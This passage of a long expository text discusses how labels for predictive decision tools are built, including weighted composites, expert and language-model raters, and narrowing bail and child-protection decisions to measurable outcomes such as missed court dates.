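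The weights matter less when the outcomes rise and fall together. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) studied the 2009 Human Development Index, which ranked countries on life expectancy, literacy, school enrollment and income. The official weights ranged from 11 to 33 percent, but the four measures were so strongly correlated that each had about the same influence on the ranking. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights in such a case "little more than cosmetic". An institution whose outcomes are this strongly correlated could use almost any one of them alone. The choice of weights matters most when the outcomes conflict, which is also when an institution most needs a composite.

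A stated weight can also give a false impression of an outcome's influence, because outcomes that vary more have a larger effect on the total. If the outcomes are uncorrelated and outcome i has standard deviation σᵢ, its share of the composite's variance is:

wᵢ²σᵢ² / (w₁²σ₁² + … + wₖ²σₖ²)

Suppose an employer gives sales and satisfaction a weight of 0.5 each, but the standard deviation is 10 for sales and 1 for satisfaction scores. Sales contribute 0.25 × 100 = 25 to the combined label's variance, and satisfaction contributes 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. Sales therefore account for 25 out of 25.25, or 99 percent, and the employer is ranking people almost entirely by sales despite the equal weights.

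A developer can prevent this by dividing each outcome by its standard deviation, but correlations can still distort the result. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work, all on the same scale. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 with each other and not at all with publications, the squared correlation with the total is 0.66 for teaching but 0.23 for publications. A professor could fairly complain that research counts for much less than the dean said. In the 2008 Times Higher Education ranking of universities, the ratio of teachers to students had an official weight of 20 percent but about 9 percent of the influence.

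Changing the weights does not always solve the problem. Paruolo and colleagues found that many indexes would need some negative weights to give every outcome its intended influence. A university could then lose points for doing well on something the ranking was supposed to reward.

The best weights for prediction may also differ from the importance people attach to the outcomes. In Milli and colleagues' model of a social media feed, ignoring attempts to manipulate the ranking, the best weight for a behavior is proportional to how well it distinguishes posts that users value from posts they don't, divided by the variance of the noise in its predictions. If sharing a post distinguishes twice as well as clicking on it, but the noise in its predictions has four times the variance, sharing should get half the weight of clicking. A court can't apply this formula to dangerousness because it doesn't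 know how well each record distinguishes dangerous people from safe ones.

People may also change their behavior to suit the weights. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each one five times the weight of a like. Internal evidence showed that the high weight on angry reactions led to more misinformation and toxic content. In leaked documents cited by Milli and colleagues, European political parties complained that a change to the algorithm had forced them to make their messages more negative.

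### One criterion or several

Psychologists who study hiring have argued for decades about whether to combine measures of job performance into one score. Dailey (1990) reviews the dispute in *An Empirical Investigation of Criterion Development*. In 1944 Herbert Toops insisted that every worker in a study needed a single general score for success. Defenders of this view point out that an employer has to make one decision about each applicant, so someone has to combine the measures eventually. A formula combines them the same way for everyone, while a manager who does it mentally may never explain how.

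Edwin Ghiselli argued in 1956 that even the simplest job has no general factor of performance for a single score to measure. Separate scores also preserve useful information. For example, Dailey collected records of bank tellers' cash errors, customer complaints and supervisors' ratings. A composite could give the same score to a teller who makes few errors but annoys customers and a friendly teller who miscounts the money, even though they need different training. Robert Guion thought combining measures made sense if they were highly correlated, but that is when a composite is least useful to an employer.

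Hubert Brogden and Erwin Taylor proposed in 1950 to convert every measure into money. A bank records cash shortages in dollars, and it could estimate how much business it loses after each complaint. If a complaint costs the bank $80 on average, a teller with three complaints and $100 in shortages has cost it $340. The weights then have a clear meaning, and an employer that mainly wants profit can explain them. But as Bryant Nagle objected, many measures of success have no obvious dollar value. A hospital might estimate what a nurse's mistakes cost in lawsuits, but few people would accept that figure as the full harm to patients.

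Frank Schmidt and Leon Kaplan suggested in 1971 that people who wanted a composite were trying to make good decisions for an employer, while those who wanted separate criteria were also trying to understand behavior. Schmidt and Kaplan recommended using a composite to make the decision and analyzing the criteria separately to understand behavior. *Composite and multiple criteria*, a study of trainee bricklayers, similarly concludes that neither approach is better for every purpose. Using both is a sensible compromise for research, but an applicant still receives one decision and the composite still needs weights.

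A researcher can choose weights without deciding what matters, either by giving more weight to the more reliable measures or by using whatever weights make the composite easiest to predict. *The development of a criterion composite for sales success* (1979) reports that a composite was more predictable than either productivity or length of service. Greater predictability could be useful, but it does not show that the composite was a better measure of success. Nagle thought the only defensible method was to have people judge how relevant each measure was, which raises the question of whose judgment to use.

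One data scientist interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues wanted to predict the "academic work ethic" of new college students by combining test scores and grades. The data scientist used test scores to estimate what grades each student should have earned, and treated lower grades as a sign of poor work ethic. The students the model flagged were more willing to copy homework, and its predictions matched who later stayed and graduated. But a student who worked nights to support a family could have the same gap between grades and test scores, and it would be hard to defend telling that student they had a poor work ethic.

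The other data scientist used a statistical model to combine several measures of students' "engagement" with educational software. Colleagues distrusted the composite when it contradicted their belief that a new feature had worked, though this doesn't show that it was wrong. The data scientist went back to single outcomes, which were easier to explain. An institution would have the same difficulty explaining a composite score to someone it had rejected.

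### Values with no common scale

The psychologist Raymond Cattell made a more basic objection in 1957. As he put it, ten men and two bottles of beer do not add up to the same thing as two men and ten bottles of beer. Both totals are 12, but the total is meaningless unless someone has a reason for counting a man and a bottle as equal.

Money sometimes provides a common scale, but some philosophers think certain values have none. Joseph Raz proposed a test. Suppose a college can't rank either a gifted poet or a gifted chemist above the other on merit. If they were exactly equal, a slightly better chemistry grade would put the chemist ahead. If the college still can't rank them after the grade improves, they were not equal, and there may be no fact about who has more merit. A composite label, like a risk scale, would still have to rank them or call them equal.

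A weighted sum also allows enough of one outcome to make up for another. Suppose a court's label counts a petty arrest as 1 and a serious assault as 10. One defendant has a 60 percent chance of a petty arrest and a 1 percent chance of committing a serious assault. For another, the chances are 10 percent and 6 percent. Both have a predicted total of 0.7, though most people would consider the second defendant more dangerous. Raising the weight on assault to 100 would change their totals to 1.6 and 6.1, but a petty arrest that was sure to happen would still count as much as a 1 percent chance of a serious assault.

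Other formulas limit this effect. Since 2010 the Human Development Index has been the cube root of the product of its three parts, so a country can less easily offset a very low score on one part with high scores on the others. An employer can also set a minimum for each outcome. Someone still has to choose the formula or the minimums, and neither method can rank the poet and the chemist if there is no correct ranking.

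The usual reply is that institutions make these trade-offs anyway. A college with one place left has to choose between the poet and the chemist, whether or not their achievements can be measured on the same scale. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, show how to estimate the trade-offs in decisions made without a composite. They studied PROGRESA, a Mexican program that gave money to poor families. Using experimental data, they estimated how much each type of household gained in consumption, child health and school attendance. They then looked for the weights that best explained how the program had ranked households.

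The program was more likely to select indigenous households, but they gained so much more from it that its ranking was consistent with giving them 11.7 percent less weight than other households. The analysis also showed that the government should have favored richer households if it cared only about school attendance, and indigenous households if it cared only about health.

Björkegren and colleagues say that these weights are consistent with the policy but may not be what officials intended. The method assumes that outcomes left out of the analysis had no value, and its estimates of the weights on health and schooling relative to consumption were imprecise. It also needs experimental evidence about people the program rejected, which courts and child protection agencies rarely have.

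Their work partly supports the reply, because it shows that a policy can contain unstated trade-offs. But a single decision reveals much less than a formula does. An employer that hires Femi shows at most that its weight on sales is between 0.43 and 0.53. The employer may not have a fixed weight, and might prefer Grace for a shop with many elderly customers and Erin for a new branch that needs sales quickly. A composite would apply one rate to all of these jobs unless the employer wrote a different formula for each.

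Applying the same weights to everyone protects people from arbitrary decisions, but it also means that any mistake in the weights affects every case. A judge must somehow weigh petty crime against violence, but that does not justify a ratio of 10 to 1.

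## Using expert judgements as the label

Instead of writing down a ratio such as 10 to 1, a court could ask people to read whole cases and rate how dangerous each defendant is. Their answers are expert-elicited labels, and the people who give them are raters. A college could make a label for merit in the same way:

1. Choose the raters, such as five experienced admissions readers.
2. Write the question, such as "How strong is this applicant's claim to a place, from 1 to 5?"
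3. Show every rater the same 2,000 past applications.
4. Combine the answers for each application, usually by averaging or majority vote.
5. Train a model to predict the combined rating.

A model trained on the judgements of five admissions readers predicts what those readers would say about a new applicant, which may differ from how the applicant would do at college. If the readers undervalue people who worked for a few years before applying, the model will too. In an example from *Against Predictive Optimization*, some medical images may contain signs of disease that doctors can't see. Doctors will label those images healthy, and a model trained on their labels will learn to do the same.

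Good ratings also take a lot of time. Waters and Miikkulainen (2013), in *GRADE*, put a full review of an application to the University of Texas's computer science PhD program at 10 to 30 minutes. At 20 minutes per review, having five readers rate each of 2,000 applications would take more than 3,300 hours in total. Developers can avoid this work by using decisions an institution has already recorded, but these usually give only one person's view of each case.

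### Witnesses, judges and weights

Institutions ask experts for different kinds of judgements. A radiologist who reports a fracture is making a factual claim that another scan could disprove. A panel that decides whether a home is unsafe is applying a norm, and no test could settle a disagreement about that norm. A dean who ranks sample applicants reveals how much weight she gives to grades and research, and a developer can copy those weights into a formula.

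A dispute over police bullets in Denver shows why it helps to keep these roles apart. In 1974 the police wanted hollow-point bullets, which they said were better at stopping a person from firing back. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that these bullets caused worse injuries. Both sides had ballistics experts supporting them. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes how two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, helped end the dispute. They asked policymakers which effects of a bullet mattered, and asked the ballistics experts only to rate each bullet on those effects. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers suggested equal ones. The formula identified a bullet that was more effective than the existing one and less likely to cause serious injury, and the city council accepted it.

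Luckily for Denver, one bullet was better than the old one in both respects. A college choosing between a gifted poet and a gifted chemist has no such option, so the weights it chooses matter more.

An expert who rates a defendant's dangerousness has to predict what the defendant will do and judge whether it would be serious enough to count as danger. A court could separate these tasks by showing raters what released defendants went on to do and asking them only to judge its seriousness. A model could then predict those ratings, so the raters would not have to predict anything. The court would still not know about hidden violence or what detained defendants would have done if released.

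### Asking about facts or about rules

Raters may answer differently when asked whether something breaks a rule than when asked about the facts the rule depends on. *Judging facts, judging norms* tested this with four invented rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. The researchers collected 2,000 images or short texts for each rule and recruited raters through an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

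One group of raters did not see the rule and said whether each of three features, such as "high skin exposure", was present. The researchers counted a violation whenever a rater marked at least one feature. The other group read the rule and said whether the image or text broke it. Twenty people from each group rated every item, which gave 40,000 judgments per group for each rule.

The two methods should logically give the same result, but raters found fewer violations when asked about the rule. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and pets. The two groups differed significantly on 3.5 percent of individual comments and 37.8 percent of individual meals. Telling the first group the purpose, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the gap.

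The researchers then trained models on both sets of labels and tested them against the second group's answers. Models trained on the factual labels reported too many violations, and lost as much accuracy as if 20 to 40 percent of the training labels had been corrupted. This test assumes that direct judgments about the rule are correct, so it can't show that they were. But one explanation the researchers offer for the gap is that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer could harm someone. A court would probably want that caution in a finding of dangerousness, and might lose it by building the label from a checklist. The gap could be larger or smaller for judges or caseworkers applying real rules.

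When an outcome is factual, experts' observations of specific features can predict it better than their overall judgement. Dawes cites a study in which expert doctors coded the features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated the overall severity. The overall ratings barely correlated with how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that used the coded features did predict it. The researchers could discover this because they knew when each patient had died. Nobody has a similar fact for checking a panel's view that a home is too unsafe for a child.

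### What averaging removes

Averaging several ratings makes them more reliable. If r is the reliability of one rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If five raters each have a reliability of 0.4, their average rating has a reliability of 2 / 2.6, or about 0.77. But anything the raters share counts toward reliability, including their prejudices.

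Suppose people rate how dangerous defendants are, and the variance of one person's ratings is 100. Of this, 20 comes from real differences in dangerousness, 20 from a prejudice that all the raters share and that is unrelated to dangerousness, and 60 from random error. Averaging the ratings of several people reduces only the random error.

| Number of raters | Reliability | Correlation with real danger |
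|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.71 |

Five raters are clearly better than one. Beyond that, reliability approaches perfection while half of what the label measures is still prejudice.

Commitment orders often require two psychiatrists to agree. Two psychiatrists had certified each of the Baxstrom patients, few of whom turned out to be violent. A second signature protects against one doctor's carelessness or malice, but less against a mistake that both doctors learned in training or took from the same file.

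### Patients as witnesses to their own pain

Changing who does the rating can help more than adding raters. Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, using a scale that doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade, which seemed to suggest that the extra pain came from something outside the knee, such as stress.

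Researchers tested that explanation by training a neural network to predict each patient's own pain score from the X-ray. They trained it on 2,877 patients and tested it on 1,295 others. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced the difference in pain between Black patients and others by 9 percent, while adjusting for the network's score reduced it by 43 percent. The X-rays therefore contained signs related to pain that the grade did not reflect. The network also predicted pain better than the grade did within racial groups, so it was not just identifying patients' race. When the researchers left Black patients out of the training data, adjusting for the network's score reduced the difference by about half as much.

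Patients' reports were a better label than the doctors' scale for finding the physical causes of pain, but the network's score still accounted for only 16 percent of the variation in pain, compared with 10 percent for the grade on the doctors' scale. The study did not test whether patients with high scores would benefit from surgery.

Patients know their own pain better than anyone else does, but few people know their own dangerousness or merit as well, and defendants and applicants have strong reasons to give favorable answers. Child safety is closer to the knee example, because an older child may know things about a home that no caseworker has seen, although fear or loyalty could keep the child from reporting them.

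### Models of a judge

A model trained on an expert's ratings can be more accurate than the expert. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalyzed ratings by 29 clinical psychologists, who had used personality test results to rate 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 test scores that best reproduced the ratings, without using the patients' diagnoses.

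The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the models of their ratings averaged 0.31. For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the model did better than the person. Goldberg explains this with two equations:

model's accuracy = G × Rₑ

judge's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ is the correlation between the diagnoses and the best possible weighted sum of the test scores, which was 0.46. G is the correlation between that sum and the model of the judge, which averaged 0.68. Multiplying them gives 0.31, the correlation between the model of the judge and the diagnoses. Rₛ measures how closely judges stick to their own weights. It averaged 0.77, so inconsistency reduced the 0.31 to 0.24. C measures any insight that a weighted sum can't express. It was only 0.08, which added back about 0.05. The total of about 0.29 is close to the 0.28 that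 Goldberg observed.

A model has none of the inconsistency that tiredness and distraction cause in a person's judgements. Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings also removed most of this inconsistency and raised the correlation to 0.35, compared with 0.33 for a model of that average. An institution that can afford a large panel therefore gains little accuracy by modeling it, though a model would be cheaper to use on new cases.

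Dawes doubted that these models captured much expertise. He and a colleague, Corrigan, replaced the experts' weights with random ones, keeping only the direction of each effect, so that higher grades still counted in an applicant's favor. They also tried weighting every variable equally. The table shows average correlations with the outcome.

| Prediction | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
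|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Graduate grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The figure for the Oregon admissions committee's own judgments, 0.19, is based on only 23 students, but the pattern is the same throughout. Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining that information. A developer who wants weights may therefore learn more by asking experts which facts matter than by collecting thousands of their overall ratings.

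That conclusion depends on having an outcome to predict. If a college wants to know how much hardship should count toward merit, equal weights are just another opinion. A model of judges' decisions also doesn't correct mistakes the judges share. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's warning that if judges have "common misconceptions" about some of the evidence, the model will misuse it too.

### Relying on experts only where they agree

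Since most agencies record only one worker's decision on each case, they can't count how many of their workers would have agreed. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, propose a way to estimate this:

1. Train a model to predict workers' decisions from the recorded facts.
2. Select the cases where the model gives one decision a probability of at least 95 percent.
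3. Remove cases where that prediction depends on one or a few workers. To find them, calculate how the prediction would change if each worker's past decisions counted slightly more.
4. Use the workers' decision as the label for the cases that are left, and the recorded outcome for all the others.

The researchers tested the method on 46,544 referrals to the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County from 2010 to 2014, before the county introduced its screening tool. The recorded outcome was placement in foster care within two years. They withheld two other outcomes from the models, whether an investigator substantiated the report and whether the agency offered services to the family.

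A model trained on placement often gave low priority to families whose reports were substantiated or who received services. A model trained on screeners' decisions found more of these families but was much worse at predicting placement. A model trained on the combined label was better than the placement model at identifying both kinds of family, and it predicted placement about as well. About 50 percent of the referrals in its top-scoring quarter involved a Black child, little different from the 49 percent under the placement model.

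This is good evidence that screeners notice families who need attention but probably won't lose a child. It is weaker evidence about danger, because the agency's staff also decide whether to substantiate a report and provide services.

The method also supplies labels where outcomes are missing. If screeners always reject a certain type of call, the combined label records their rejection. This may be reasonable if the calls are obviously trivial, but the label could also mark children as safe because every screener makes the same mistake.

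De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that decisions alone can't show whether consistent experts are right. They showed the danger in a simulation based on emergency room records, in which they defined which patients truly needed priority. A model trained on hospital admission had an AU-ROC of 0.80. A model trained on the combined label scored 0.82 when half of the simulated experts turned away every woman, but 0.60 when all of them did. The method can therefore filter out a prejudice that some experts hold, but it reproduces one that they all share. The researchers suggest checking whether the combined label greatly changes how often the model selects people from different groups. A large change is a reason to investigate, though it could also mean that the old label was biased.

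### Whose judgment, and what to do with disagreement

The choice of raters can determine the label. Suppose six police officers and four public defenders read the file of a man charged with selling drugs. All the officers call him dangerous and none of the defenders do, so a majority vote labels him dangerous. If the panel had four officers and six defenders who voted the same way as their colleagues, the majority vote would label him safe. A larger panel with the same mix of professions would not solve this problem.

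The court could instead keep the groups' answers separate and train a model to predict each group's answer. A judge would then see that police officers would probably consider a defendant dangerous and public defenders would not. This is more informative than a score of 60 percent, which could also mean that every rater was unsure. The judge would still have to release or detain the defendant, but would know the disagreement was about whether drug dealing counts as danger.

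Sometimes an institution has good reason not to preserve disagreement among raters. *Judging facts, judging norms* discusses Röttger and colleagues' distinction between labeling projects that record raters' different beliefs and projects in which all raters apply one set of guidelines. If a legislature has decided that drug dealing alone does not make someone dangerous, a rater who thinks otherwise should follow the law. But if the legislature has left the question open, detailed guidelines would let whoever wrote them settle it without a vote.

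### Language models as raters

Language models can rate thousands of files for much less than a human panel would cost. A developer could average several models' ratings, but this reduces error only to the extent that the models make different errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The four models in the resume-screening audit described earlier also shared an error, as all were more likely to choose the stronger resume if it came second. Averaging their answers would not remove this error, but a developer who knows about it can show each pair in both orders.

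Developers usually check a language model's ratings against human ones, but this can be misleading if more than one answer is reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examine the problem in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. A person who has to choose one answer may pick "unsafe" when "uncertain" would also have been acceptable, and a model that outputs "uncertain" will then look wrong. Across 11 rating tasks, the usual check sometimes selected a model that performed up to 31 percent worse than the one selected when people could mark every answer they found reasonable. The tasks involved judging text, but caseworkers who have to tick one box on a form face the same difficulty.

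Using a language model to extract facts is easier to defend than using it to make normative judgements. If a model extracts from case notes that a caseworker arranged a safety plan, someone can check the notes. But when a model rates an applicant's merit as high, the college still has to explain why it adopted the view of merit behind that rating. The model can generate an explanation, but it may not describe what led to the rating.

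### A named panel or past practice

The best argument for using experts' judgments as labels is that someone has to apply the contested norm. If a law doesn't define "dangerous", a developer who trains a model on rearrest has already chosen a meaning, perhaps only because the data were available. A court that uses a panel can publish the members' names, the question and the instructions, and a defense lawyer can ask a member why she rated one defendant more dangerous than another. The court can hide defendants' names and addresses from the panel and give members enough time to judge each case. *Judging facts, judging norms* recommends collecting judgments under conditions like these instead of copying historical decisions.

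However, the panel members can explain only how they rated old files, because they never see the new defendant whom the model scores. If his brother has offered him a room in a distant town, the panel might have considered that important, but the score will not reflect it unless the data include such offers. Being able to question the panel is therefore more useful for challenging the label than for challenging an individual score.

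Labels based on old decisions can also turn past practice into a standard. The system that Waters and Miikkulainen built for the University of Texas learned from the computer science department's earlier admissions decisions and scored each new applicant by how likely the committee was to admit them. It could take into account how often the committee had admitted people from the applicant's college. Suppose the committee had accepted 2 of 40 applicants from one college and 20 of 40 from another. A new applicant from the first college would be at a disadvantage even if the committee had been wrong to reject most of the other 38.

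The label was sensible for saving time, because the department wanted to know which files its committee would find easy to decide. Someone still looked at every application, and the developers estimated that the system cut reviewing time by at least 74 percent. They also told reviewers to pay particular attention to publications and awards, which the model did not include. But the savings came largely from giving many files only a quick check, which leaves a committee fewer chances to discover that it has underestimated a college. The committee's new decisions can also become training data for the next model.

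A new panel could break this cycle by rating old applications without knowing whom the committee had admitted. The panel would have to rate them again whenever ideas about merit changed, and each round with five readers and 2,000 applications would take another 3,300 hours.

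## Narrowing the decision to what can be measured

If a court trusts neither arrest records nor a panel's ratings as a label for dangerousness, it can instead predict one well-defined event, such as a missed hearing, and use the prediction only for the part of the decision that depends on that event. A high chance of missing a hearing is a reason to phone the defendant the night before, but not to treat the defendant as dangerous. The judge has to decide about danger in some other way.

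### Four ways to narrow a decision

The simplest way to narrow the decision is to predict different events separately. *Disentangling Flight Risk from Dangerousness* (Gouldin, 2016) found that most US pretrial tools merged flight and danger into one score for "pretrial failure". The exception was the PSA, which scored them separately. Suppose one defendant has an 18 percent chance of missing court and a 2 percent chance of arrest for violence, while another has chances of 4 and 16 percent. If the two events never happen to the same person, both defendants have a 20 percent chance of pretrial failure. But the first probably needs a reminder, and the second may need an order to stay away from a victim. Gouldin argues that federal and state laws already require judges to assess the two risks separately, and that merging them may lead judges to overestimate both.

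Missed hearings also include different kinds of cases. Koepke's *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information* distinguishes defendants who flee, those who stay in the area but keep avoiding the court, and those whose absence would have been easy to prevent. A court could count a missed hearing as flight only if the defendant left the state or stayed away for a year. That label would be closer to what the law means by flight, but a small county might have too few such cases to train a model.

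Koepke, who also co-wrote *Danger Ahead*, commented on proposed California court rules on behalf of Upturn and several civil rights groups. The groups would prefer courts not to use risk scores at all. If courts do use them, Koepke would let a score support release or an offer of services, but never detention, because a judge may detain someone only if no conditions of release would be enough, and the tools estimate what will happen if the defendant gets no help. If a defendant's chance of missing court is 30 percent without help and 10 percent with it, only the 10 percent matters for detention.

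A label is easier to defend when courts use it only to release people early, because those released have little to complain about. The people who aren't released early may still have a complaint. If police make arrests more readily in one neighborhood, fewer of its residents will get low scores. Judges can also infer that the defendants who remain for hearings are riskier than average, even without seeing their scores. Suppose police would rearrest 11 out of 100 defendants, and the court immediately releases the 60 with the lowest scores, who account for 3 of the 11. The other 40 account for 8, a rate of 20 percent, compared with 11 percent for the whole group.

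A court could also use scores only at the extremes and hold a full hearing for everyone in the middle. The MacArthur researchers did something similar when they left a quarter of their patients unclassified, and caseworkers who disregard middling scores do it informally. But this works only if the risk at the extremes is high or low enough to decide the case. Few people would jail someone over an 8.6 percent chance of a violent arrest, which is the rate in the group the PSA flags, so in bail decisions this approach amounts to using scores only for release.

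The remaining option is to apply legal rules before the score. In *Changing Bail Laws*, Schnacke (2018) recommends that the law first list the charges for which a court may detain someone, a list he calls an eligibility net. A "further limiting process" would then restrict detention to people whose extreme risk only a jail can manage. A court could not detain someone charged with shoplifting, for example, whatever their score. Schnacke is enthusiastic about risk tools, but warns that courts can easily misuse them, for example by detaining everyone with a high score.

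Research has undermined the old assumption that a serious charge means a high risk, so a rule that limits pretrial detention to people facing serious charges will miss some dangerous people. A prosecutor can also make someone eligible for detention by choosing a more serious charge. The better argument for the rule is that the state should not jail people before trial over minor accusations, whatever a model predicts.

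### When a forecast is enough

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) contrasts the umbrella decision described earlier, which needs only a forecast, with the decision to pay for a rain dance, which is worthwhile only if the dance causes rain.

Let x be the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff, meaning how good the result is for the decision-maker. The effect of a little more of the action on the payoff has two parts:

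dπ/dx = ∂π/∂x + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂x)

The first part is the direct value of the action, which can depend on Y. An umbrella is worth more in heavy rain, so estimating its value requires a forecast. The second part is the value of changing Y through the action, and estimating it requires knowing how the action affects Y. This part is zero for an umbrella, which doesn't affect the rain, but it is the only part that could give a rain dance any value. Kleinberg and colleagues call decisions like the umbrella "prediction policy problems."

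Their main example is hip and knee replacement. Surgery is painful and recovery takes months, so it does little good for a patient who dies soon afterward of something else. Using insurance claims for 98,090 older Americans who had the surgery in 2010, they predicted who would die between one and twelve months later. They left out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused them. Overall, 4.2 percent of the patients died in that period, but about 44 percent of the riskiest 1 percent did. (The article's text gives 56 percent, which appears to be the share who survived.)

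Death within a year is a very clear label, but predicting it does not settle who should have surgery. Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that giving the places of the riskiest 10 percent of patients to other eligible patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations, but would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year, almost four for each futile operation avoided. Whether that is a good trade depends on the payoff, which their framework assumes the decision-maker already knows. In bail, people disagree about the payoff because they disagree about which harms count as danger and how bad jail is. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg's later study of bail, also concludes that better predictions are useful only if someone specifies the payoffs.

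Kleinberg and colleagues list bail among their prediction problems. If the only choice is between jail and unconditional release, the court mainly needs to predict how the defendant would behave on release, because it already knows roughly how jail before trial affects whether someone misses court or commits a crime outside.

That defense fails if the decision has effects the court does not already know. Koepke cites research in which detention made people more likely to commit crimes after their cases ended, enough to cancel out the gain in safety. A forecast that stops at the trial date leaves out those later crimes. Courts also have more than two options, some of which are meant to change the outcome. Liu and colleagues describe courts using the same risk scores to choose people for supervised release, which can mean anything from counseling to an ankle monitor. Evidence on whether supervised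 release works is mixed, and closer surveillance can make things worse by catching more minor breaches of the conditions.

Suppose counseling would reduce one defendant's chance of missing court from 50 to 45 percent, and another's from 25 to 10 percent. A program with one open place would prevent more absences by helping the second defendant, but it would choose the first if it ranked them by risk. Most decisions in child protection and many in education raise the same problem, because the agency or college acts to change what happens.

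### Reminding people instead of ranking them

Courts that want better attendance can send everyone a reminder instead of predicting who will miss a hearing. In New York City, about 40 percent of people with a summons for a minor offense, such as drinking in public, missed their court date in 2015. The form they received had the date near the bottom and mentioned the warrant for missing it only on the back. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah helped the city move the date to the top and print the warning in bold on the front. *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (2020) compares people who got an officer's last old forms with people who got the same officer's first new ones. The new form reduced the share of people who missed their date by 6.2 percentage points, from 47 percent.

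Fishbane and colleagues also randomly assigned people who had given a phone number to receive three text messages or none. Of those who got no messages, 37.9 percent missed court. Messages of any kind reduced this by 8 percentage points, and the most effective version, which combined a warning with advice on planning the trip, reduced it by 9.9 points. Only 11 percent of people had given a number, and they were already slightly more likely than others to appear in court.

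*Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of text message reminders on 5,709 clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California, including people charged with felonies. It also lists five earlier randomized trials, including the one in New York and one by Emanuel and Ho in a mid-sized metropolitan area. The table shows how many people missed court or received a warrant for missing it.

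| Trial | People | Without texts | With texts | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants, 2017 | 946 | 22.5% | 24.3% | No |
| Defendants, date not given | 10,228 | 13% | 11% | No |
| New York City, 2016–17 (best message) | 23,243 | 37.9% | 28.0% | Yes |
| Mid-sized metropolitan area, 2018–19 | 30,870 | 21% | 12.8% | Yes |
| Defendants with housing, 2021 | 1,096 | 50% | 44% | No |
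| Santa Clara County, 2022–23 | 5,709 | 12.1% | 9.7% | Yes |

Text message reminders probably reduce missed court appearances, but the size of the effect varies a lot. Cicero Institute (2026) cites four trials in which texts reduced missed appearances by 20 to 40 percent, but that range leaves out the weaker results in the table. *Court Date Reminders Reduce Court Nonappearance* (2022), a meta-analysis of 12 studies with 79,255 people, covers postcards and phone calls as well as texts. It found a clear reduction overall and a slightly larger one in studies that excluded felony cases.

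In Santa Clara, the share of clients jailed for a missed court date also fell, from 6.6 to 5.2 percent. At about 60 cents per case, the county would spend roughly $43 on messages to keep one person out of jail. The true cost could plausibly be from $23 to $300, but even $300 is low compared with the cost of jailing someone.

These trials also suggest that the label "failure to appear" covers more than flight. A text message will not change the plans of a person who is determined to flee, so the absences that messages prevented were probably not flight. Some people may have decided to skip court and then changed their minds when they read about the warrant, but in New York, messages that did not mention any penalty still reduced absences by 6 points, or about a sixth. At least that share of recorded failures to appear seems to have been due to forgetfulness or confusion.

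Most absences still happened, and the reasons for them are less clear. *Increasing appearance rates via reminders* (Alicea-Lozada, 2025) cites a report that people often miss court because they lack transportation or childcare or can't miss work. Yet according to J-PAL's *Can Transportation Subsidies Reduce Failures to Appear in Criminal Court?*, subsidized transit had little effect in a pilot in King County, Washington. The pandemic interrupted that study, so it is weak evidence that transportation doesn't matter, but it does suggest that courts should test even remedies that seem obvious before relying on them.

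A court can send text reminders to every defendant, so it doesn't have to defend a label for deciding who gets them. A county with only 50 places in a program that drives people to court would still have to choose among defendants. Nobody has found a text message that prevents violence as cheaply as reminders prevent missed court dates.

### Questions to ask before building a tool

Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, sketch a set of questions for deciding whether to build a predictive tool at all. They worry that the usual checklists assume that the tool will go ahead and ask only whether its developers have completed every step. Their questions are, in short:

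1. What is the decision for, and which decisions come before and after it?
2. What would the decision-maker ask an oracle who could answer anything about the future?
3. Which recorded outcomes come closest to the oracle's answer, and for which people are they likely to differ from it?
4. Does the decision affect the outcome, or whether anyone records it?
5. What evidence connects each feature to the outcome the oracle would predict?
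6. How do the people in the data differ from those the tool will score?
7. What would the tool add to the information that decision-makers already have?

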